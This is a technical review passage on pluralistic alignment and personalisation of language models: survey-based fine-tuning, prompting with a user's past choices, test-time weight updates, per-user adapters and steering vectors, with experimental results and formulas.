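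They tested it on a collection of more than 90 tasks, including surveys, individual ratings and draws from random distributions. For three model families with between 8 and 14 billion parameters, they compared the pretrained model with the company's post-trained, instruction-tuned version. They tried three prompt formats on the instruction-tuned models and counted the best result. Even so, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly raised it in only 7. Nearly all the others showed no significant difference. Two of the seven improvements were on predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what these models are trained on. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

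Instruction tuning harms the models' probability estimates more than their best guesses. One task was to predict a person's answers in the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The pretrained Gemma model was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 40.4%. But the average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability assigned to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The instruction-tuned model guesses nearly as well but assigns its guess a probability close to 100%. This may matter little when an assistant needs one good answer for Ben, but it prevents the model from accurately representing how opinions vary.

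Spectrum Tuning, the remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose, starts from the pretrained model. Each training sequence contains a description $z$ of a task or person, followed by inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_j$ from that one source in random order. The loss counts only the outputs:

$$-\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j).$$

When the model predicts $y_1$, it has only the description and the first input, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers in proportion to how likely each one is. Each further output gives it more evidence about the source, and it does best by updating its predictions to fit. A fifth of the training sequences leave out the description, so that the model also learns to rely on examples alone. The model goes through the data only once, which discourages memorising.

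On tasks from sources not used in the training, the tuned models were as accurate as the pretrained ones in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. Their loss was lower in 14 of the 15. They matched the distribution of people's answers better in 10 of 21 comparisons and equally well in another 10. The largest gain was in usability. When given a question without examples, the tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the pretrained models.

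The tuned models often only match the pretrained ones, which supports the premise of prompt-based steering, at least for models that have not been post-trained. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to erase a model's ability to be steered by prompts. When Sorensen and colleagues started Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned models, the average distance from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from the pretrained ones. However, Spectrum-tuned models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on general tests, so a developer can't simply replace an instruction-tuned model with a Spectrum-tuned one.

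In a controlled experiment reported in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, always training towards the same side of a value such as individualism. They then told each model to answer by the opposite principle. At first the models followed either principle well. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt requested, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

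A model might fail in this way because it doesn't recognise which answer expresses the requested principle, or because it recognises the answer but doesn't choose it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the model to identify the matching answer. In most cases where steering failed, recognition failed too, and refusal to choose a recognised answer accounted for a small share. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability, while the model's ordinary answers mostly stayed on the side it had been trained towards. The loss may also be less complete than multiple-choice tests suggest, since some models that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. The experiment identifies a mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in commercial products, whose post-training combines many aims and is less one-sided.

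### Training on survey answers

If post-training were the only obstacle, a good prompt to a pretrained model should be enough. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested this on American opinion surveys, using pretrained models because earlier work had found them better at the task. They also built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions, 3,229 of them used for training, and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one question.

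For a question $q$ and a group $g$, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the people's answers and the model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a \mid q, g)\,\log \frac{p_H(a \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, g)},$$

where $p_H$ is the share of the group that chose answer $a$ and $p_\theta$ the probability the model gives it. Suppose a group splits 60–40. A model that predicts 70–30 has a loss of 0.02, while one that predicts 90–10 has a loss of 0.31, because it gives so little probability to an answer that 40% of the group chose. Training on the most popular answer alone would push the model towards 100–0.

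Suh and colleagues compared the trained model with several prompts. One gave the group's characteristic as a question and answer, another gave a first-person biography ("I currently reside in the South"), and a third told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group. A fourth included five similar questions with the real results. The table gives Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from the survey, which is how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the prediction into the real result. Neither set of test questions overlapped with the training questions, and the General Social Survey comes from a different organisation.

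| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer as a member | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Five questions with real results | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| First-person biography | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| Question and answer about the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

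The last row is the floor set by chance differences between samples of respondents. On OpinionQA, the best prompt closed 27% of the gap between equal guessing and this floor, and fine-tuning closed 57%. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Telling the model to answer as a member of the group, probably the most natural way to ask, did worse than equal guessing.

A model could match survey results more closely just by learning how Americans answer in general. To rule this out, Suh and colleagues checked whether Llama-2-7B's predictions for groups with different levels of education differed in the same way as the groups' survey answers. In the surveys, groups disagree more when the gap in their education is larger. The prompted model's predictions didn't follow this pattern, but the fine-tuned model's did, even though its training data included only two of the six education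 levels.

Fine-tuning also worked for groups that were missing from the training data. The data included no age groups, yet the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those over 65. On average, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between the prompt and the floor for unseen groups, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

This transfer suggests that the model already associated age with opinions, and that fine-tuning taught it to use such associations when a prompt names a group, rather than only adding facts about particular groups. More data still helped, though a quarter of the dataset gave about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would lower Mistral-7B's error from 0.096 to 0.07.

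### Rewarding the right perspective

SubPOP trains a model to reproduce a whole distribution of answers. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) sets the simpler task of picking the one answer that fits a given perspective. In Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of moral dilemmas, the model has to classify whether a value such as the right to life supports an action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, it has to predict a group's most common answer.

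They compared prompting with supervised training and with reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, writing out its reasoning each time. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, accuracy | OpinionQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
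| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on answers | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on human reasoning | 78.7% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 72.3% |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by almost 19 points on both datasets, enough to overtake a much larger model that had only a prompt. Most of that gain came from supervised training on the answers. Reinforcement learning added about four more points, and on Value Kaleidoscope it needed only 10% to 20% of the examples to match the other methods. With Qwen2.5 7B on OpinionQA, it beat supervised training by less than one point. All these methods need labelled examples from the same kind of task, and some of the improvement may come from learning each dataset's labelling conventions,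 which partly determine when to answer "neither".

The reward also ignores disagreement within a group. If 51% of liberals choose an answer, the model gets the full reward by giving that answer every time. A developer who wants to represent the other 49% needs a loss like SubPOP's.

Training a model to role-play can reduce the variety of its answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a personality questionnaire as each of 1,144 detailed personas, then measured the share of real respondents whose answers were close to those of a simulated person. The share was 47% for Llama-3.1-8B but 16% for a version fine-tuned to play literary characters, which chose the midpoint of the scale for 84% of its answers. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 64%, compared with 38% for a role-playing version. Both role-playing versions gave more varied answers than their originals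 on moral questions, so the effect depends on the task. Training on SubPOP rewards a model for matching the real spread of answers, whereas training it to play individual characters convincingly doesn't necessarily produce a realistic population.

### Examples without human labels

The strongest recent evidence for prompting comes from *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026). Its method puts examples of a group's opinions in the prompt, but a pretrained model supplies the answers, without any survey data from the group. The method relies on opinions tending to go together. It first gives random answers to a list of questions on behalf of a group, such as Republicans. It then changes the answers one at a time and tends to keep a change if it makes the answers easier for the pretrained model to predict from one another. The final answers go into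 the prompt of the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which answers new questions.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the inferred examples worked as well as real survey results. On questions from an international survey, the model gave a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with the inferred examples and 71.2% with the real ones. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Both kinds of example did substantially better than a prompt that only named the group.

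Mahbub and colleagues also altered some of the inferred answers to make them less consistent with one another, while keeping the same number correct. Accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points, which cancelled the whole benefit of having examples on the international survey. The Bayesian account would predict something similar, since less consistent answers point less clearly to one kind of person for the model to imitate.

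These results suggest that the models contained more than SubPOP's prompts revealed. Twenty coherent answers are much better evidence than a label like "lives in the South", which gives a model little information. But the two experiments measure different things. Mahbub and colleagues score the most common answer, so a model can do well by treating every Republican as a typical one, which SubPOP's measure would penalise. Choosing examples for their coherence could easily encourage such stereotyping.

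The method also depends on how well pretraining covered a group. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made the predictions for Brazil worse. When Mahbub and colleagues added real answers to the four questions about Nigeria that the model was least certain of, accuracy rose by 33 points to 70%. With four randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42%. The model at least partly lacked the Nigerian perspective, and a few facts in the prompt supplied much of what was missing without any change to the weights.

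Size matters as well. The smallest model tested, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with the inferred examples than with none on three of the four datasets.

### Current frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than today's best, and stronger models follow prompts better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It compared Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with an open model of a few tens of billions of parameters, which Imam had fine-tuned on more than 12 million published results from about 40 European countries. Each model had to predict how a group had answered a question, given the question, the national result and a description of the group.

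| | Fine-tuned open model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of group differences, familiar surveys | 84.3% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| Answers misplaced, familiar surveys | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Answers misplaced, new questions | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |

"Answers misplaced" measures the error in the predicted split: a figure of 5% means that one predicted answer in twenty belongs under a different option. On surveys like those it was trained on, the fine-tuned model had a small lead in direction, but it was within the margin of error. On new questions, the prompted models were more accurate. Imam's company sells a product based on the fine-tuned model, so the comparison is unlikely to have favoured Claude. SubPOP's large advantage over prompting therefore doesn't seem to hold for frontier models, at least for this task. However, the Claude models' training data may have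 included some of the published results, and the national figure gave every model a good starting point.

Predicting a group's answers is also different from answering as its members would. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first estimation and the second emulation, and compares them on 59 questions about economics. For estimation, the model states what percentage of a group would choose each answer. For emulation, it plays one member of the group in each of many interviews, and the researchers count the answers.

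Post-training generally improved estimation and consistently harmed emulation. With Olmo-3 32B, the share of misplaced answers fell from 22% before post-training to 19% after it in estimation, but rose from 27% to 43% in emulation. The pretrained models made groups about 30% more alike than they really are, while the post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, as one would expect from caricature. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best estimator, with 14% misplaced, but companies don't release the pretrained versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't measure how much post-training has harmed emulation in those models.

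There is some evidence that the difficulty persists in large models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), telling models to act as a human participant had little effect on how they behaved in a learning task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now more than a year old, did change how it chose goals, but its choices did not become more like the participants'.

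If frontier models estimate a group's opinions well but emulate them badly, a developer can divide the work. The model first estimates how the opinions are distributed, ordinary software draws one position at random from that distribution, and a new prompt asks the model to answer from that position. The software would have to draw a whole set of related opinions for each simulated person, because independent draws for each question would combine views that few real people hold together.

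## Should a user's past choices go into the prompt or the weights?

Suppose a reward model predicts Ben's next choice from four of his past ones. Each past choice is a pair of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". If the labels are swapped, the choices describe someone with the opposite tastes, so the prediction should change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Using Context Is Not Enough* and found that 85.95% of initially correct predictions stayed the same after the swap.

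Listing Ben's past choices in the prompt won't help much if the model can't tell what he liked from what he disliked. The alternative is to store them in weights, either a few temporary ones or a separate adapter for each user.

### Reversing the labels

Wang and colleagues trained small reward models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, to predict the choices of simulated users. They reversed a few labels in the users' histories. Because this doesn't always imply a different answer, they kept only the reversals after which every simulated user who fitted the altered history would prefer the other response. A model that used the labels correctly would have changed all its predictions in these cases, but the trained models changed 14.05% on average.

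The models used the examples in some way. One dataset has the two simulated users from Poddar and colleagues' experiment, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. On this dataset, adding the examples raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new questions was only 53%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because each training case came with its own random selection of past choices. A model could learn which answer went with which selection without working out what the user liked, but that would not help it with a new question.

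Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't solve the problem. With such an instruction, the share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on this dataset but fell from 21% to 8% on a similar one with four simulated users.

These results come from reward models, which output a score, and may not apply to models that write answers. A text generator usually gets a profile or things the user has written, and it can pick up vocabulary and style from these without interpreting labels. The reward models were also tiny and saw only four choices per user. Larger models seem to do better with real people's choices. In the SynthesizeMe experiment, well-chosen examples helped Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training that could have taught it shortcuts.

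### Writing choices into temporary weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, P-TTT, builds the labels into the calculation, so the model doesn't have to connect them with the right responses itself. The feed-forward network in each layer ends by multiplying a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. At the last token of a response, $k$ summarises the question and the response. P-TTT computes this vector for both responses in each of the user's past choices and changes $W$ in every sixth layer:

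$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^{c} - k_i^{r})^{\top}.$$

Here $k_i^c$ and $k_i^r$ are the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses in choice $i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The vector $v$ comes from the part of the reward model that produces the score, and it represents a direction that raises the score. In the simplest case, where $v$ has length one and is exactly the scoring direction, one past choice changes the score of a new response with vector $k$ by

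$$\Delta r = \eta\,(k^{c} - k^{r})^{\top} k.$$

Suppose Ben chose a technical answer with the vector $(1,0)$ over a plain one with $(0,1)$, and $\eta = 0.5$. A new technical answer with the vector $(0.8, 0.2)$ gains $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$ points, and a new plain answer with $(0.2, 0.8)$ loses 0.3. If Ben had made the opposite choice, both changes would have the opposite sign.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, reversing all the labels exactly reverses the change. The prediction may still be the same, because the original weights also contribute to the score. In the label test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its predictions.

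The table shows how accurately each method predicted choices between new responses when using the half-billion-parameter model. MRM fine-tunes a small set of parameters for each user, starting from values that earlier training made easy to adapt.

| Method | Two simulated users | Four simulated users | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
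| Variational Preference Learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT's lead might be smaller with larger models. Variational Preference Learning performs at chance here with two simulated users, but Poddar and colleagues reported 76% for the same kind of users with a seven-billion-parameter model.

P-TTT is also fast. After one pass over the past choices, it can leave them out of the input, which made it 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model that reads them every time. It was 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the reward model for each prediction. Putting the choices back into the input barely changed its accuracy.

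The method belongs partly to all three families in the Apple taxonomy. It adapts to the user at test time, but only after developers have trained the reward model to use these temporary changes, with a loss that depends on the user. It also amounts to a representation of the user. Adding up the updates gives

$$W_u - W_0 = \eta\, v \Big(\sum_i (k_i^c - k_i^r)\Big)^{\top},$$

so everything an altered layer retains about Ben fits in one vector, the sum in brackets. A system could store that vector as a user embedding and rebuild the weights when it needs them.

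### A separate adapter for each user

An adapter can store a user's history in weights for longer. Most adapters use a method called LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB.$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ has 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

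OPPU, the method in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), gives each user a separate adapter. It first fine-tunes a shared model on other people's data to teach it the task, then freezes that model and trains each adapter on one user's history. The adapter learns to produce the outputs if the history contains matching inputs and outputs, such as abstracts and the titles an author gave them, and to predict the next word if it contains only tweets.

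These results are for Llama-2-7B, on the 100 users with the longest histories in each task. The retrieval columns use the four past items that best match the question.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Adapter | Adapter and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
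| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

Even for these very active users, retrieval beat the adapter on five of the seven tasks in the full experiment. The adapter did better at paper titles and at predicting a user's product ratings.

Adapters have an advantage when nothing in the user's history resembles the new question. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only each user's 100 least relevant items. On paper titles, the score with one retrieved item fell from 50.5 to 47.5, no better than without personalisation, while the adapter's score fell from 51.9 to 49.3. A user's general habits can evidently help with an unfamiliar subject. On tweets, though, retrieval still scored higher than the adapter, at 54.3 against 52.8.

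### Retrieval compared with adapters

OPPU's shared model first learned from other users' data. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained each adapter on only one person's data. They trained 37,560 adapters for FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, across the seven LaMP tasks.

Retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%. Accuracy on film tags was 35.9% without personalisation, 36.0% with an adapter, 43.0% with retrieval and 43.1% with both.

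The difference from OPPU's results is probably due in part to the amount of data. The average history in Salemi and Zamani's tasks ranged from 16 to 205 items, whereas OPPU's test users averaged between 56 and 960. An adapter without a training stage shared across users also has to learn both the task and the user's preferences from the same few records.

Salemi and Zamani checked whether the length of a user's history mattered. On five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with longer histories. Retrieval was less likely to help these users, perhaps because the right item is harder to find in a larger collection. The analysis counted only whether each user's results got better or worse, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The task of writing paper titles was an exception. When the adapter made a researcher's titles worse, the researcher was usually not the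 main author of most papers in their history, so the adapter may have learned their co-authors' style.

The length of a user's history may matter less than how similar its items are. *Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts each past item into a vector and finds the point where a user's items lie closest together. Its concentration score is the items' average similarity to that point, with a correction for users who have a tight core and a few distant items. Someone who tags only science fiction films would score higher than someone with a dozen unrelated interests.

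The study compared adapters, retrieval and a combination that used the full history for both. It also tested its own method, PUR, which trains the adapter on the items near the centre and leaves the rest for retrieval. When a new question falls near the centre, PUR answers without retrieval.

| Task and users | Adapter | Retrieval | Both in full | PUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, most scattered | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
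| Film tags, most concentrated | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Paper titles, most scattered | 46.2 | 48.2 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Paper titles, most concentrated | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.5 | 51.2 |

For users with scattered histories, adding an adapter to retrieval lowered scores, presumably because the adapter learned from noise. For users with concentrated histories, the adapter alone slightly outperformed retrieval. Among users whose histories were similarly concentrated, the length of the history hardly affected how the methods ranked.

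Each group contained only ten users, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence. Yang and colleagues also tested nine ways to divide the history and used these same results to choose the best one for PUR's scores in the table. They then fixed the division for each level of concentration, and PUR still came first on four other tasks.

Which method works better also depends on the task. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. OPPU predicted product ratings with an average error of 0.35 stars, compared with 0.62 for retrieval. But retrieval did better on paper titles, scoring 45.9, while OPPU scored 42.6, the same as the model without personalisation.

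*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) tests a simpler alternative that puts the user's full history in the prompt. This scored 49.5 on paper titles and 47.9 on tweets, against 46.8 and 37.9 for OPPU, but OPPU again made the smallest errors on ratings. Ratings depend on stable habits, such as how many stars someone gives for faint praise, and an adapter can learn these from hundreds of reviews. For titles, the words and subjects in a few related papers matter more, and the model can copy those from its prompt.

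For most users, the prompt is therefore the better place to start. An adapter is worth considering for someone with a long, concentrated history and a repetitive task, though adding one to retrieval usually brings only a small improvement. All these experiments used models with at most 11 billion parameters. Stronger models use long prompts better, so the prompt's advantage is probably larger with them.

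### Learning more from a short history

Training an adapter on one person's data makes no use of what could be learned from other people's data. Developers can use that data to train a hypernetwork, a network that takes a user's history as input and outputs the adapter's weights. After being trained once on many users, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new user without further training.

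*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough for a phone. An adapter shared by all users raised the average score from 23.1 to 33.1. Fine-tuning a separate adapter for each user raised it only to 33.3, and 60% of users did better than with the shared adapter. Adapters generated by the hypernetwork raised it to 34.1 and helped 77% of users. Adding examples of the user's past behaviour to the prompt of the model with the shared adapter helped only 37% of users, though it helped 61% with a larger adapter.

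These results support putting a user's past choices into the weights when the model is too small to learn much from its prompt. But almost all the improvement came from the shared adapter, as it did in PerFit's tests on writing tasks.

Other people's data can also show what makes one user different. Most histories contain only texts that the user wrote or liked, without preference pairs or complaints. Methods that learn from binary feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, don't need pairs, but they still need negative examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the target user's texts as thumbs-up and a sample of other users' texts as thumbs-down.

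This goes wrong if the model treats every text by someone else as a bad example, because Ben's taste overlaps with other people's. In Ma and colleagues' tests on paper titles, two standard methods that treated all other texts as negative scored 49.1 and 50.7, below both an ordinary OPPU adapter (51.0) and a shared adapter (51.4).

Their method, C-BPO, corrects for the overlap. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of other people's texts would suit Ben as well as his own do. Let $L_{\text{others}}$ be the average loss from treating other people's texts as negative, and $L_{\text{user}}$ the average loss from treating Ben's texts that way. The loss for the texts that really differ from his taste is then

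$$L_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{others}} - \alpha L_{\text{user}}\big).$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.4$, $L_{\text{others}} = 0.9$ and $L_{\text{user}} = 1.2$, the texts that suit Ben account for $0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.48$ of the 0.9. The other 60% account for 0.42, an average of 0.7 per text. Training minimises this corrected loss together with the ordinary loss for Ben's texts as positive examples. The maximum stops the estimate from falling below zero, because a negative estimate would encourage overfitting.

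With Mistral-7B, C-BPO scored 53.9 on paper titles and 35.3 on product reviews, where OPPU scored 31.9 and retrieval 27.2. It helped most when the user differed clearly from the other people in the sample. When there was little data about the target user, adding more texts by others made the results worse, so the method can't fully replace a personal history. The experiments also didn't include real negative feedback from users, such as thumbs-down ratings, which would show what a user dislikes more directly than other people's writing does.

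### Strong disagreement and safety

Most of these comparisons measure how well a system imitates a person's writing or habits. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested eight methods on predicting which response a user would prefer, using datasets that differ in how much people disagree. In one synthetic dataset, P-SOUPS, users hold opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style, and at least one user disagrees with the others on every pair of responses. In a dataset of human choices between summaries, people disagree on only 49% of pairs.

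When users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. On the summaries, all the methods except retrieval performed about equally, because a shared reward already predicts most choices when people largely agree.

The best method overall trained one reward model for everyone, along with a vector for each user. It beat a separate reward model for each person by up to 6%, which suggests that people with different tastes still have much in common. The separate models came second, but they were trained on thousands of choices per user.

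Retrieval did worst, with accuracy close to chance. The system showed Llama-2-7B a user's three most relevant past choices and asked which new response the user would prefer. The result fits the label test, but the model is old, and Dong and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to its limited ability to learn from examples.

Fine-tuning a separate reward model on each user's preferences could also weaken the safety and reasoning abilities it had gained from earlier training. Dong and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which one response is clearly better. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the two synthetic datasets but stayed roughly stable after fine-tuning on the summaries.

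This result covers only scoring, but the errors could easily carry over to what a chatbot tells its users if a developer used such a model to train the chatbot or choose among its drafts. Personal preference data rarely contains examples about safety, so nothing in the fine-tuning preserves what the model learned about it earlier. A profile in the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it can still encourage a model to go along with a harmful preference.

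### Storage, privacy and changing tastes

The methods also differ in what it takes to run them and to remove or update what they store.

| | History in the prompt | P-TTT | Adapter per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage per user | The text itself | The past choices, or one vector per altered layer | 55 MB for FlanT5-XXL |
| Preparation | At most an index for searching | One pass over the choices | Seconds to minutes of training, or more |
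| Deleting one item | Delete the text | Leave out that choice | Train again without it |
| Adding a new preference | Immediate | Immediate | Requires further training |

By Salemi and Zamani's figures, a full copy of FlanT5-XXL takes 45 gigabytes, about 800 times as much as one adapter.

Training time varies widely. Tan and colleagues trained 100 adapters one after another in 12 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the task, or about seven seconds to seven minutes per user. Salemi and Zamani made many more passes over each user's data and tried several adapter sizes, and their experiments took over 10,000 hours of processor time.

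Models usually answer faster with an adapter than with retrieval. For one user in Yang and colleagues' film-tag test, the model took 0.85 seconds with an adapter and 1.75 seconds with retrieval. Most of the extra time went on processing the longer prompt, since searching one person's history is quick. PUR was 14% to 47% faster than the most accurate alternative because it skips retrieval for some questions. However, a company with many users must load the right adapter for each request, which adds overhead.

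Whether the prompt or the weights are more private depends on who runs the model. If Ben uses a company's assistant, retrieval sends parts of his history to that company with each question. He can avoid this by training and running an adapter on his own computer, but he needs a model whose weights he can download. Tan and colleagues present owning one's adapter in this way as one of OPPU's main benefits. If the company trains the adapter instead, it needs his whole history.

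*Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* compared how much adapters and standard fine-tuning memorise by trying to extract training data from three language models. It extracted less from the models with adapters, although some design choices increased memorisation. If only Ben can use his adapter, nobody else can extract what it memorises. Shared adapters, hypernetworks and C-BPO all learn from other people's data, so they don't have this protection.

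Deletion is simplest when the system stores text. If Ben wants the assistant to forget an old conversation, the company can delete it from his history, along with any summary based on it. With P-TTT, each choice adds its own term to the weights, so the system can rebuild the weights from the remaining choices. An adapter mixes all its training examples, so removing one reliably means training the adapter again. Deleting the whole adapter is easy, but removing Ben's data from a shared model is much harder.

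Changing tastes cause similar problems. If Ben leaves heating repair to teach beginners, he can edit his profile, and a system that favours recent items will soon retrieve his new lesson plans. His adapter will keep producing technical answers until someone retrains it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that OPPU learns from the whole history and cannot resolve conflicts between old and new interests. P-TTT can add new choices immediately, but its sum gives old and new ones the same weight. Unless the system removed the old choices first, Ben would have to make many new ones to outweigh them.

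Sometimes a user wants a change for only one answer. Song and colleagues found that explicit instructions to write in a warm or critical tone weakened the personal features that existing methods had learned. They call this a failure, but if Ben asks for a warm reply to an upset customer, he may want the instruction to override his usual style. Their method represents the user as an adjustable vector in the input, so the system can reduce or strengthen the personal style for each request.

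## Does steering activations work better than asking?

Ben can get technical answers by asking for them in a sentence. A developer could instead add a steering vector for technical writing to the model's activations. Experiments like the one with *FleetPilot* don't show which works better, because they combined the vector with text about the user in the prompt. A fairer test compares a vector for a trait with a written request for the same trait.

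### Thirty-six writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested how widely steering vectors work. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a language model to score trait expression and coherence, and for each vector chose the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

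Even at these settings, some vectors had little effect and others made the text incoherent. In both models, the ten most effective vectors included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues note that a formal tone affects the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. An ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token, which suits a formal tone better.

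The vectors came from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When the models had to write emails or summarise articles, many vectors had less effect, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and sections with headings transferred badly in both models, though tweet style became stronger. The scoring may explain some of these changes, because a different judge graded the new tasks on a different scale.

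In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rate simple steering vectors as more reliable than prompts, whose effects vary with the wording. But they consider the evidence mixed on whether these vectors carry over to new tasks, and the Columbia results support that caution.

Ben may want his answers both formal and in bullet points. One way to combine $n$ vectors is to scale them to the same length and add their average:

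$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

Each trait then gets half the total strength when there are two traits, and a quarter when there are four, unless the developer raises $\alpha$. The other methods in the table use the strengths chosen for each vector separately. The table shows how far the average expression of two traits steered together fell below their scores when steered alone.

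| Method | Qwen, fall in expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, fall in expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

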